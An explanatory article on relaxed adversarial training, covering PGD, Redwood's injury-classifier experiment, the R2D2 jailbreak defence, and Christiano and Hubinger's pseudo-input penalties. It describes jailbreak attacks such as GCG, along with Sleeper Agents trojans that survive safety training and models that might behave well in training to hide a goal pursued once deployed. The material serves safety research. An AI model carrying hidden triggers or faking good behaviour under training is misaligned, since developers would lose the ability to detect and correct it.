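# Relaxed adversarial training: pseudo-inputs, latent attacks and other ways to find failures in neural networks

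## Adversarial training and what it means to relax it

Adversarial training is a method for making neural networks more reliable by training them on inputs that make them fail. An adversary, which may be a person, another model or an optimisation procedure, searches for these inputs. Much of the early work dealt with image classifiers, which can misclassify an image after a change too faint for a person to notice. For example, a classifier that correctly labels a photograph of a pig can label it an airliner after a little noise is added. Developers now also use adversarial training on language models, partly to defend against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to comply with requests it normally refuses.

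Adversarial training needs an adversary that can produce inputs on which the model fails, but for some failures no one can produce such an input. For example, a model might misbehave only when its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a published number that no one has yet factored. Relaxed adversarial training gives the adversary an easier task than finding a real failing input, such as describing a situation in which the model would fail or disturbing the network's internal state directly.

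### A network as a function

A trained network is a function that takes an input x, a list of numbers such as the brightness of each pixel, and computes an output, such as a probability for each possible label. The function depends on the network's parameters θ, a set of up to many billions of numbers. Training adjusts these parameters, and they normally stay fixed afterwards. The network computes its output through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers (a vector) into another. The vectors between the input and the output are the network's hidden activations, also called its latent state.

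A language model first splits text into word pieces, called tokens, and looks up a vector for each one, its embedding. The table of embeddings is finite, so real text can only produce the vectors in the table and nothing in between. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) treats the embeddings as the first latent state of a language model. It also describes a network as two functions in sequence, where f turns the input x into hidden activations and g turns those into the output, so the whole network computes g(f(x)). An adversary can therefore change x before f runs, or leave x alone and change f(x) before g runs.

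The loss, L(θ, x, y), measures how bad the network's output on x is when the right answer is y. Its gradient gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes when each parameter or input value is changed slightly. Training uses the gradient with respect to the parameters θ to change them so that the loss falls. An attacker can instead hold θ fixed and use the gradient with respect to x to change the input so that the loss rises. This works well on images, where a pixel can become slightly brighter, but it does not work directly on text because there is no small step from one token to the next.

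### Average case and worst case

Ordinary training lowers the average loss over a large set of examples. *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (lecture notes by Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018) points out that this objective doesn't account for an adversary, so, unsurprisingly, the resulting networks are easy to attack.

The simplest case is a linear model, which multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. An adversary who may change each number by at most ε can shift the output most by raising every number with a positive weight by ε and lowering every number with a negative weight by ε. This shifts the output by ε times the sum of the weights' sizes. For an image of 784 pixels in which every weight has size 0.1, an ε of 0.1 gives a shift of 7.84. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and typically shift the output by about 0.28. A network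 can therefore withstand a lot of random noise and still fail when an adversary chooses a small change.

Average-case performance is how well a model does over the inputs it typically receives, so a rare failure hardly affects it. Worst-case performance is how the model does on the permitted input it handles worst. Machine learning systems are usually judged by their error rate on test data, but Mądry and Kolter point out in *Adversarial Robustness* that the data a system receives in use differ from the data it was trained on, which means that even the average is taken over the wrong inputs.

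How much the worst case matters depends on the stakes. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) distinguish settings where no single action is catastrophic, and the aim is good average performance, from settings where one action can be, and developers have to avoid the worst failures. Worst-case and average robustness also call for different tests. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studies models that do part of their reasoning in hidden activations. It measures worst-case vulnerability with attacks that use the model's gradients, and average robustness with a fixed set of altered inputs that does not adapt to the model.

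### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the adversary into the training objective itself:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\ x+\delta,\ y)\right]$$

In the formula, δ is the perturbation the adversary adds to the input, and S is the set of perturbations it may use. In the experiments by Mądry and colleagues, S contains every δ that changes no pixel by more than the radius ε. The inner step holds the parameters fixed and searches S for the perturbation that raises the loss most. The outer step adjusts the parameters to lower the average of these worst losses over the data distribution D. Mądry and colleagues trace optimisation problems of this kind back to the statistician Abraham Wald.

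The maximum is inside the minimum, so the adversary moves second. *From adversarial examples to training robust models*, a chapter of an online tutorial, explains that the adversary therefore chooses its attack with full knowledge of the parameters. This makes the objective demanding but also appealing, because if the loss is small for every perturbation in S, then by definition no permitted attack succeeds.

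The objective takes the worst case only within a small neighbourhood of each example and then averages over the examples, so that guarantee doesn't cover inputs far from all of them. It also assumes that the inner step finds the true maximum, which is generally infeasible for all but small networks.

### One round of projected gradient descent

The standard way to approximate the inner step is projected gradient descent (PGD). Despite its name, PGD here takes many small steps up the gradient, because the attack is meant to raise the loss. For MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digit images, Mądry and colleagues set ε to 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. A round of training went roughly as follows.

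1. Take a batch of images with their correct labels.
2. Move each image to a random point within the permitted range, so that no pixel differs from the original by more than 0.3.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and shift every pixel by 0.01 in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If a pixel has moved more than 0.3 from its original value, set it back to the limit. This is the projection.
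5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there have been 40 of them.
6. Update the parameters to lower the loss on the altered images, with the original labels as the right answers.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an older attack that needs less computation, takes a single step of size ε. This works well only if the gradient at the starting point is a good guide to the whole neighbourhood, which it is not for large ε. Networks that Mądry and colleagues trained on these one-step attacks learned to handle those examples but showed no robustness to PGD.

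Step 6 treats the altered image as ordinary training data, although the image depends on the parameters. Under certain conditions, Danskin's theorem allows this, since the gradient of a maximum can be computed by finding the maximising point and taking the gradient there with the point held fixed. Neural networks do not meet these conditions, and PGD finds the maximum only approximately. The justification for the procedure is therefore the empirical finding that the loss under attack falls steadily during training.

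Whether PGD comes close to the true maximum is also an empirical question. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different points, but their final losses were very similar, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, but acknowledged that a few isolated points with much higher loss might still exist.

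Adversarial training made networks much more robust to attack on MNIST. An ordinarily trained network labelled 99.2% of the clean test images correctly, but only 6.4% after a one-step attack. The adversarially trained network labelled 98.8% of clean images correctly, and 89.3% under the strongest attack in the tests, which used 100 steps and 20 restarts. Results were weaker on CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs, with 87.3% accuracy on clean images and 45.8% under attack. Network size also mattered, since very small networks trained against PGD assigned every image to the same class.

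PGD also takes a lot of compute, because every step requires another forward and backward pass through the network. Researchers still use it as a benchmark for methods that need less. In *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, Johnson and Rim (2026) describe a method that uses as much compute as 2.8 PGD steps per pass over the data. It performs as well as 40-step PGD training only for perturbations up to about 1.2% of the input's size.

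### Which failures matter

A network trained this way learns to resist one set of perturbations. The tutorial chapter reports that adversarial training cut a small MNIST network's error under attack from 71% to 2.8%. It also warns against reading too much into the figure, since networks are very good at exactly the kind of data they have trained on. Attacks with more steps and random starting points barely changed the result, but they all stayed within the same radius. The set people care about, all the images that look much the same to a human, is extremely hard to specify.

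For a language model or an autonomous system, the set is even harder to specify, and no developer can expect such a system never to make a mistake. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano narrows the problem by distinguishing two kinds of failure. In a benign failure, a system performs badly because it meets a situation it cannot handle, and it may behave erratically or serve an outside attacker. In a malign failure, the system still works competently, but towards a goal that nobody intended. Christiano considers it neither necessary nor possible to rule out benign failures in the worst case, but has more hope of ruling out malign ones. He concedes that the distinction is not always clear. A system that starts with a slightly mistaken guess about what someone wants, and searches hard for the plan that best satisfies that guess, ends up working against that person.

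Under these definitions, a misread digit and an ordinary jailbreak are both benign failures. The jailbreak counts as benign however harmful the output, because the model is doing what an attacker wants and has no unintended goal of its own. Most measurements of adversarial training therefore concern benign failures, but much of the interest in relaxing it comes from worry about malign ones. A model with a hidden goal might behave well on every input a developer could construct, so the developer would need to find the failure without the input that triggers it.

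### What a relaxation is

In optimisation, to relax a problem is to enlarge the set of permitted solutions so that the search becomes easier. Applied to an adversary, this means a set Z that contains a counterpart of every real input, along with other things besides. The counterpart of a sentence might be the hidden activations it produces. Because nothing real has been left out, the worst case over Z is at least as bad as the worst case over real inputs:

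$$\max_{z\in Z}\ \text{harm}(z)\ \ge\ \max_{x\in X}\ \text{harm}(x)$$

Here X is the set of real inputs, and each has the same harm as its counterpart in Z. So if the model behaves acceptably everywhere in Z, it behaves acceptably on every real input. A search over real inputs gives only a lower bound on the worst-case loss. If PGD finds an attack with a loss of 5, the worst case is at least 5 and could be much higher.

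A larger set can be easier to search if its structure suits the search method. Tokens are separate points, but the space around their embeddings is continuous, so a search can follow gradients through it. A description may likewise be easy to write even when the thing it describes is impossible to make. Casper and colleagues also hypothesize that failures that are hard to trigger through the input may be easier to trigger through hidden activations, because a network gradually compresses its input into the concepts it uses for its task.

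Relaxation can produce false alarms. Casper and colleagues observe that the mapping from one layer to the next does not usually cover every possible vector, so there are internal states that no real input produces. An adversary free to set such states may find failures that could never happen. In the extreme case, an adversary that can set the last hidden layer without any limit effectively chooses the output, so every model fails. Training against impossible failures may also reduce the model's ability on ordinary tasks.

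A relaxed adversary can also miss real failures. Many practical methods search only within a radius ε of the activations that known inputs produce, and an unfamiliar input may produce activations well outside it. These methods are relaxations in a looser sense, because the inequality above no longer has to hold. Even when Z contains every real input, a gradient search may stop short of the worst point. In either case, a search that finds no failures doesn't prove that none exist.

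A wider radius reduces misses but adds false alarms, so the right radius is hard to choose. For images, human eyesight gives a rough standard for how large a perturbation should be, but there is no such standard for hidden activations. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) allows perturbations of length 2.0 at four depths of language models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters, while *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) uses a limit of 6.0. Activations differ in scale between models and layers, so these numbers alone don't show which adversary is stronger.

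The main relaxations differ in what the adversary can change and what its search returns. An ordinary input-space attack comes first, for comparison.

| Method | What the adversary may change | What it returns | Does a real input result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input-space attack | The image or text itself | An input on which the model fails | Yes |
| Pseudo-input | The description of a situation | A condition under which the model would behave unacceptably | No |
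| Certified bound | Any values within a region that encloses everything the real inputs can produce | A proven limit on how badly the network can behave | No |
| Probability estimate | The inputs or internal states over which it estimates the risk | An estimate of how likely a failure is | Not necessarily |
| Embedding attack | The vectors that stand for tokens | Altered embeddings that cause a failure | Usually not, as few such vectors match a token |
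| Latent attack | Hidden activations at one or more layers | Altered activations that cause a failure | No, and possibly no input could produce them |

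## What training on concrete attacks achieves and misses

Relaxing the adversary's task produces false alarms, so it is worth doing only if training on real inputs leaves important failures unfixed. Ziegler and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested how well training on real inputs works on a language task. They wanted a system that would never make one particular kind of mistake, and they let the adversary use any text, not just small changes to existing examples.

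### The injury classifier

The system received three sentences of a story and had to add one more that introduced no new physical injury to any character. A generator, a 2.7-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned on fan fiction, proposed sentences. A 304-million-parameter classifier estimated how likely each sentence was to contain an injury, and the system discarded any that scored above a threshold. An injurious sentence that got past the classifier counted as a catastrophe.

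The team chose injuries because people without special training can recognise them. No program could check for them reliably, so contractors labelled all the data. The team trained the first classifier on 166,210 story snippets, about 10% of them injurious. If a contractor was unsure about a snippet, the team treated it as injurious.

The team then attacked the classifier in three rounds, and after each round trained a new classifier on data that included the snippets collected so far. In the first round, contractors wrote injurious snippets by hand and could submit a snippet only if the classifier scored it below 5%. This gave 1,492 training examples, though contractors labelled only 46% of them as injurious. In the second round, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased the handwritten snippets, and the team kept the 12,514 paraphrases that the classifier failed to reject.

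For the third round, the team built a tool to help the contractors. It used the gradient of the classifier's score with respect to each token's embedding to find and highlight the words that most affected the score. When a contractor clicked on a word, the tool listed plausible replacements, sorted by how much each would lower the score. The contractor chose the new word and made sure that the snippet still described an injury. This round produced 4,904 training examples.

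### What the training changed

The team measured robustness by how long contractors took to find a failure. The table gives the average times, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Classifier | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 20 minutes (16–24) | 13 minutes (12–14) |
| After all three rounds | 44 minutes (31–67) | 26 minutes (24–29) |

Training roughly doubled the time contractors needed to break the classifier, with or without the tool. But the tool, though fairly simple, offset most of this gain. Contractors with it took only a little longer to break the trained classifier than contractors without it took to break the original.

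Later classifiers also caught more of the attacks that contractors had aimed at earlier ones. The attacks that beat the final classifier worked nearly as well on its predecessors, which suggests that the remaining failures were old weaknesses rather than side effects of the training. The remaining failures also seemed milder. The worst sampled snippet that fooled the original classifier revealed that a character had lost a hand, while the worst that fooled the final classifier only implied that someone's father had died. The evidence for this difference in severity is thin because one researcher rated only ten snippets per classifier, though without knowing which classifier each snippet had fooled.

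Adversarial training made no visible difference on ordinary stories. The team collected 100,033 new snippets, of which 2,447 were injurious. The original classifier missed two of these, and the three later classifiers missed three, two and two. The test could show that training had done no harm, but there were too few misses to tell whether it had made failures rarer.

Much of this reliability came from a very strict threshold. The system rejected any sentence that the classifier gave more than about a 0.2% chance of injury, which meant discarding roughly a quarter of the harmless sentences. This barely affected quality, because a story can continue in many ways. Contractors preferred the filtered sentences to unfiltered ones about 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference in quality. Ziegler and colleagues leave open whether such strict filtering would work as well for other kinds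 of open-ended writing.

The team later concluded that it had fallen well short of its aim. In about 40 minutes, one researcher used the tool to write a snippet in which a man's eyes explode and he dies. The final classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of being injurious, which was below even the strict threshold. The classifier also hadn't learned properly from the attacks it was trained on. At an ordinary threshold of 50%, it passed more than 99% of the tool-assisted snippets held back from training, although most of them were injurious. The team suspected that much of the measured gain came from recognising the contractors' habits rather than from recognising injuries better.

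Some of this was due to how the team ran the experiment. It told contractors to push the score as low as they could while keeping the snippet injurious, which led them to write borderline cases. It also updated the classifier only once while the contractors were using the tool, so they could repeat tricks that already worked. And a small classifier can miss an injury because it doesn't understand the sentence, which is a benign failure in Christiano's sense. A larger model might do better, but that wouldn't be evidence about malign failures. The result is therefore better evidence of how hard robustness is to achieve than of whether adversarial training can achieve it.

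### A trigger the adversary does not find

Redwood's contractors knew what an injury looked like and could write examples. A trojan is harder to find because the model behaves normally unless its input contains the trigger. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues gave language models trojans that made them act deceptively when a trigger appeared, then tried to remove the behaviour with standard safety training.

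*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) reviews the experiment. The trojans survived safety training that included reinforcement learning from human feedback (which rewards answers that people prefer), supervised fine-tuning on example answers, and adversarial training. After adversarial training, the models showed fewer outward signs of deception but kept the underlying behaviour, which made the trojans harder to detect.

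Suppose a model misbehaves whenever it sees a certain trigger, and occasionally when it doesn't. An adversary that never produces the trigger can find only the occasional failures. Training on these can teach the model either to drop the behaviour altogether or to confine it more strictly to the trigger. Both changes reduce the loss equally on the training examples, so the examples don't favour the safe one. Either way, a developer who repeats the search will find fewer failures, and may take this as a sign that the model has become safer.

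One objection is that Hubinger and colleagues planted these trojans on purpose, and deliberately trained behaviour may be more persistent than behaviour that arises by accident. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* treats the planting as a strength because it makes the experiment a controlled test. It argues that if safety training can't remove deception that researchers know about and are trying to remove, there is less hope of removing deception that nobody planted. It cites work by Meinke and colleagues as evidence that deception can arise without anyone designing it.

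This reply supports a narrower conclusion than the paper draws. Researchers may know that a trojan exists without giving the adversary its trigger, and a developer who had the trigger could train on it directly. The experiment is good evidence that adversarial training can make a model look safer while leaving a hidden behaviour in place, but it doesn't establish how persistent a behaviour that nobody planted would be. That behaviour might have many triggers, which would make it easier to find, or it might depend on a condition that no developer would think to test.

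### The cost of searching over text

Human attackers are slow, so developers would like an optimiser to find text that makes a model fail, as PGD does with images. But text can't be changed in small steps as an image can, so the optimiser can only use the gradient to estimate which token replacements might help. It then has to test the candidates by running the model on them, and repeat this many times. GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), a widely used attack of this kind, takes 20 minutes to produce one prompt for a model with 7 billion parameters on an A100 GPU.

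One way round this is to train on a fixed collection of harmful prompts, but then the adversary can't adapt as the model changes. Early experiments with this approach had poor results. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) kept the adaptive adversary and reduced the computation it needs by reusing its earlier work, an idea they took from faster methods of adversarial training for images. Their method, R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense), keeps a pool of 180 prompts throughout training. Each prompt comes with a target, a piece of harmful text that the adversary tries to make the model produce. A round of training goes as follows.

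1. Draw eight prompts at random from the pool.
2. Run five steps of GCG on each prompt, so that the current model becomes more likely to produce the target.
3. Update the model to make the targets less likely and a refusal more likely.
4. Return the altered prompts to the pool, where the next attack on them can start from the progress already made.

After every 50 rounds, the method resets 20% of the pool to keep the prompts varied. The update in step 3 uses two losses for each prompt x:

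$$L_{\text{away}}=-\log\bigl(1-p_\theta(t\mid x)\bigr),\qquad L_{\text{toward}}=-\log p_\theta(r\mid x)$$

Here p_θ is the probability the model assigns to a piece of text, t is the harmful target and r is a fixed refusal. The first loss grows as the target becomes more probable, and the second falls as the refusal becomes more probable. A third loss, from ordinary training on conversations, is meant to keep the model useful.

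Mazeika and colleagues ran 500 rounds in 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 processor-hours. Building eight prompts from scratch in every round would have taken more than 1,300 processor-hours for the attacks alone (4,000 prompts at 20 minutes each). However, five steps are a much shorter search than a full attack, and each prompt comes up only about once every 22 rounds.

### What R2D2 gained

The training worked well against GCG, the attack it used. GCG succeeded in 5.9% of attempts on the R2D2 model, compared with 31.8% and 30.2% on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter chat versions of Meta's Llama 2. Even when Mazeika and colleagues ran GCG for longer against R2D2, it couldn't make the harmful targets probable.

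Zephyr 7B is a better reference than Llama 2 for isolating the effect of R2D2, because it starts from the same base model as the R2D2 model and has much the same conversational training, while Llama 2 differs in many other ways. R2D2 made the model more robust than Zephyr against every attack in the comparison, but it helped less against attacks unlike GCG, including those in which another language model writes and improves the prompts. Averaged over a wider range of attacks, the R2D2 model came third, behind the two Llama 2 models that it had clearly beaten on GCG. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that developers may need to train on several different attacks to get robustness that generalises.

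R2D2 may also have reduced the model's general ability. The trained model scored 6.0 on MT-Bench, a test of knowledge and conversation, while Mistral 7B Instruct, which shares its base model, scored 6.5. Mazeika and colleagues take this to mean that R2D2 preserves general performance. But the two models were fine-tuned differently, so the half-point gap could be larger or smaller than the loss caused by adversarial training.

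These success rates also depend on what counts as success. HarmBench counts an attack as successful if the model clearly tries to do what the attacker wants, even if its answer is wrong, so that a model doesn't look safe just because it is incompetent. Some earlier tests searched the answer for particular phrases, and their success rates could change by up to 30% depending on how long an answer the model was allowed to give. Rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

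### Image classifiers in 2026

Progress is easier to follow for image classifiers because researchers have agreed on a common test. RobustBench ranks published models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks. On one of its leaderboards, an ordinarily trained network correctly labels 94.78% of clean images but none of the attacked ones.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models from RobustBench with ordinary ones. The table covers three of the four test settings. A limit of 8/255 means the adversary may change each pixel by up to 8 steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. CIFAR-100 contains small photographs in 100 classes, and ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs. The last column gives the average loss of clean accuracy compared with an ordinary network of the same or a similar design.

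| Images and limit | Most robust model, clean images | Most robust model, under attack | Average of all robust models, under attack | Average loss of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 53.44% | 7.59 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 32.12% | 17.47 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 46.69% | 8.52 points |

The best CIFAR-10 model scores 75.28%, compared with the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues reached in 2017 against a different attack. It still fails on about a quarter of the images. The leading model in each row also gets part of its score from an adjustment made after training, so adversarial training doesn't account for all of the progress. The newest of the 186 models dates from 2024, so these results may not reflect the latest methods.

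The loss of clean accuracy is hard to measure because many of the robust designs have no published version with ordinary training. For 94 of the 184 models he could match, Bunzel had to use a similar design as the comparison. When he kept only exact matches, the average loss ranged from 4.0 to 14.0 points across the four settings. The gap looks larger when robust models are compared with the best ordinary classifiers of any design, which correctly label 99.5% of CIFAR-10 images and 91% of ImageNet images. Robust models have narrowed this gap over the years but not closed it.

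The measured robustness also depends on how hard the adversary searches. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports tests of RobustBench classifiers on 1,000 ImageNet images, using 100-step PGD and AutoAttack. Eleven of them labelled between 42.3% and 56.1% of the images correctly under PGD. Under AutoAttack, with the same limit on the change to each pixel, all eleven scored 2.3 to 6.0 percentage points lower, so PGD had missed some failures that the limit allowed.

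### Language models in 2025 and 2026

An update to the International AI Safety Report (2025) lists new approaches to adversarial training of language models among the year's advances in making models more reliable and harder to misuse. But recent tests of language models mostly examine the combined result of a model's training, so they don't show how much adversarial training contributes.

A model's resistance to one attack is weak evidence of its resistance to another. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) covers five families of attack on seven models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Attacks that disguise the wording of a request had the highest overall success rate and worked at least some of the time on every model. The ranking of the models changed with how the study measured success, so it is difficult to say which was the most robust.

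Larger models were no more robust in that study. Mazeika and colleagues had also found no link between size and robustness within model families of 7 to 70 billion parameters. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measures how much computation an attacker needs instead of only counting successes. Across ten models, gradient-based attacks worked less well on larger ones, but size made little difference to low-computation attacks that put a request into a ready-made template. A developer who trains only against a computationally intensive attack such as GCG may therefore leave the model vulnerable to attacks that need less computation.

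*Risk Under Pressure* found that further safety training didn't always increase the computation needed to attack a model, and robustness sometimes fell from one stage of training to the next. Reinforcement learning for safety increased the computation needed overall, but left models much easier to attack with some kinds of harmful request than with others. Within a single model, the computation needed varied by a factor of up to about five between categories of harm. Attackers could also save computation by reusing an attack developed on another model.

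An attacker can also usually try more than once. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* reports a success rate of about 50% after ten attempts for prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into the text a model reads. Even if each attempt had only an independent 5.9% chance of success, the rate at which GCG beat R2D2, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 46% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model may refuse some requests however often the attacker tries, but a low average success rate can still allow the single failure that Redwood was trying to rule out.

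## Pseudo-inputs as descriptions of situations

Christiano gives the example of a model that misbehaves only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two primes. An adversary can understand this failure completely and still be unable to trigger it. The model can easily recognize the factors by multiplying them and comparing the result with RSA-2048, but the adversary would have to find them. Someone may publish the factors one day, and a deployed model that reads them will then misbehave.

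*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (Hubinger, 2019) extends the RSA-2048 example to any condition that is easier to recognise than to create. One such case is a model that misbehaves only on inputs from 2030. An adversary can type a false date, but a more careful model could check for accurate news from 2030, which the adversary can't supply. Another possible trigger is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved conjecture. RSA-2048 certainly has factors, but nobody knows whether such a proof exists, so the adversary can't even show that the failure is possible.

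Failures can also be too hard to find even when no cryptography is involved. Christiano imagines that the Nth failure takes 2^N seconds to find, so the 10th takes about 17 minutes and the 30th about 34 years. Doubling the search time finds only one more failure, while a widely used system keeps being used in situations its developers never tried.

### Describing the failure instead of producing it

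Developers who want a model never to fail must first decide what counts as a failure. Christiano proposes a standard of acceptable behaviour with two conditions. First, people should be satisfied with any model that always behaves acceptably and performs well on average. Second, always behaving acceptably shouldn't make the model's task much harder. Under this standard, a model may make honest mistakes or do nothing useful. Hubinger suggests that the standard might require a model to accept correction from people, or not to deceive them.

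Hubinger expects any safe system to be trained with something like a penalty for unacceptable behaviour added to the ordinary loss, but he doubts that this would be enough. Such a penalty controls only average behaviour on inputs like those in training. A model that searches for plans may also learn a goal that differs from the one its loss function rewards. It could then behave well during training to keep that goal from being changed, and pursue the goal once deployed.

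Christiano's remedy in *Worst-case guarantees* (2019) is to let the adversary describe a failing input without producing it. This description, called a pseudo-input, could be "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048" for the RSA-2048 model. An overseer with some insight into how the model works then judges what the model would do with such an input. If the overseer expects unacceptable behaviour, the model receives a penalty, and nobody has to know the factors.

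Christiano sets two requirements for the descriptions:

- It must still be feasible for the model never to behave unacceptably on any pseudo-input.
- If the model does behave unacceptably on some pseudo-input, the adversary must be able to find one easily.

These requirements conflict because allowing more descriptions makes the adversary's job easier but can make the model's impossible. For example, Christiano would allow "an input that contains X" but not "a distribution over inputs that would cause the agent to want to kill everyone". The second description already includes the failure, so no model could pass, however safe. There is a similar trade-off in mathematical relaxations, such as replacing a real distribution over attacks with a sum-of-squares pseudodistribution, which has to satisfy only some of the rules of probability.

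### The overseer, the adversary and the checker

The overseer needs to understand the model better than an unaided person could. Hubinger relies on amplification, Christiano's idea of combining a person with the model itself to make a more capable overseer. In the simplest version, a person answers questions and may consult the model M. For instance, the person might split a hard question into easier ones and ask M each of them. Hubinger calls this combination of person and model Amp(M).

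Amp(M) does two jobs in the original scheme. As the adversary, Adv(M), it names a pseudo-input on which M is especially likely to do something unacceptable. As the checker, C(M, α), it judges whether M is unacceptable on a given pseudo-input α, and returns 1 for yes or 0 for no. The penalty is the checker's verdict on the adversary's proposal:

$$L_M = C\bigl(M,\ \mathrm{Adv}(M)\bigr)$$

A round of training would go roughly like this.

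1. Ask Amp(M) to describe a situation in which M is likely to behave unacceptably.
2. Ask Amp(M) whether M really would behave unacceptably in that situation.
3. If the answer is yes, give M a penalty of 1. Otherwise, give it 0.
4. Train M to avoid the penalty while still performing well on its ordinary task.

Hubinger doesn't spell out step 4. PGD training gets a gradient directly from the loss on an altered image, but a person's yes-or-no judgement doesn't provide one. Developers would probably need reinforcement learning, or a second network trained to predict the judgement.

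Hubinger tries to fix two weaknesses of the binary penalty. Someone has to rule out unfair descriptions in advance, and it is hard to decide which ones are unfair if the adversary may otherwise describe anything. The penalty is also the same for a likely situation as for one that will almost certainly never occur.

His revised penalty replaces the verdict with two probabilities. A pseudo-input α is now a test that is true or false of each real input x, and C(M, x) means that M behaves unacceptably on x. For a pseudo-input α chosen by the adversary, the penalty is

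$$L_M = P_M\bigl(\alpha(x)\mid x\sim\text{deploy}\bigr)\cdot P_M\bigl(C(M,x)\mid \alpha(x),\ x\sim\text{deploy}\bigr)$$

Here x ∼ deploy means that x is an input drawn at random from those the model will receive in use, and P_M is Amp(M)'s estimate of a probability. The formula multiplies the chance that the situation arises by the chance that the model fails in it. A situation with probability 0.01 and a failure chance of 0.9 gets a penalty of 0.009. This is 18 times the penalty for a situation with probability 0.5 and a failure chance of 0.001, which is 0.0005. An unfair description now adds little to a safe model's penalty, because the situation it describes is very improbable.

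Some of these probabilities are strange because what a fixed model would do on a given input is a matter of calculation, and ordinary probability theory doesn't cover uncertainty about calculations. Hubinger suggests instead asking the overseer to name a fair price for a bet that pays $1 if A and B are both true and refunds the price if B is false. The fair price q must equal P(A and B) + q · P(not B), so q = P(A and B) / P(B), which is the usual definition of the probability of A given B.

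### What the penalty measures

By the same definition, the two factors multiply to the probability that an input fits the description and the model fails on it. That can't exceed the probability that the model fails at all:

$$P(\alpha)\cdot P(C\mid\alpha)=P(C\ \text{and}\ \alpha)\ \le\ P(C)$$

The two sides are equal when the description covers every failure, except possibly some with probability zero. Suppose a model fails only in situations A and B, which have the probabilities used above and never occur together. Its true failure probability is 0.009 + 0.0005 = 0.0095. Different descriptions then give these results.

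| Description | Chance of the situation | Chance of failure in it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation A | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.009 |
| Situation B | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.0005 |
| Situation A or B | 0.51 | 0.0186 | 0.0095 |
| Any input | 1 | 0.0095 | 0.0095 |
| An input on which the model fails | 0.0095 | 1 | 0.0095 |

Hubinger states in a footnote that the penalty can match the true failure probability if and only if some permitted description fits exactly the inputs on which the model fails. A reader pointed out that the "only if" is wrong, because the description "any input" also gives the exact value, even though it covers many inputs on which the model behaves well. Under the reader's corrected condition, a description with the highest score must include every failure but may also include harmless inputs.

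The correction matters because narrow descriptions can miss most of the risk. Suppose a model has 1,000 separate ways to fail, each with a probability of 0.00001. It fails on 1% of inputs, but a description of any one failure scores only 0.00001. If the adversary can describe only one narrow situation at a time, a low penalty doesn't show that the model is safe, even if the overseer's estimates are perfect.

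Broad descriptions avoid this problem but don't help the overseer. If the adversary always answers "any input", the overseer still has to estimate the model's overall failure probability. If it answers "an input on which the model fails", the overseer has to estimate how common such inputs are, which is the same task. Hubinger acknowledges that his formula moves much of the difficulty from the adversary to the probability estimate. Researchers have since worked on estimators for failures too rare to appear in ordinary sampling.

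He also asks whether to drop the adversary, and gives two reasons to keep it. Developers can restrict it to descriptions that the overseer finds easy to check. They can also train it separately by rewarding it for describing situations in which the model is likely to fail. This training also requires the restriction, because otherwise the adversary could get the maximum reward by answering "an input on which the model fails". In another variant, the adversary would be a theorem prover that has to prove, from the most probable assumptions it can find, that a failing input exists.

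The penalty applies to one random input, so a small value isn't necessarily reassuring. A model with a 0.009 chance of failing on each of 1,000 independent inputs is almost certain to fail at least once. RSA-2048 is a harder case because the model is sure to fail when the factors appear, but if only one input in a billion contains them, the penalty is at most one in a billion.

Hubinger offers a variant that treats deployment as a definite set of inputs and uses the probability that at least one of them fits the description. If there is an even chance that the factors will appear at some point during deployment, this first probability is 0.5 instead of one in a billion. The second probability in the variant is that, for some input, fitting the description implies failure. In formal logic, any input that doesn't fit the description satisfies this condition automatically. The second probability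 should instead be the chance that the model fails on at least one input that fits, given that at least one input does fit.

### Failures that happen at random

For some failures, a developer doesn't need pseudo-inputs. Suppose a model has the same small chance of misbehaving at every step, whatever the input. If the model has behaved acceptably in n training steps, the developer can use that record to estimate how likely it is to misbehave at least once in m steps of deployment.

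Hubinger assumes that the steps are independent and that training and deployment inputs come from the same distribution. Let p be the chance of acceptable behaviour at each step, and suppose that every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely at first. After n acceptable steps, the probability density of p is (n + 1)pⁿ. The chance of m more acceptable steps is pᵐ, so averaging over p gives

$$P(\text{at least one failure})=1-\int_0^1 (n+1)\,p^{\,n}\,p^{\,m}\,dp=1-\frac{n+1}{m+n+1}=\frac{m}{m+n+1}$$

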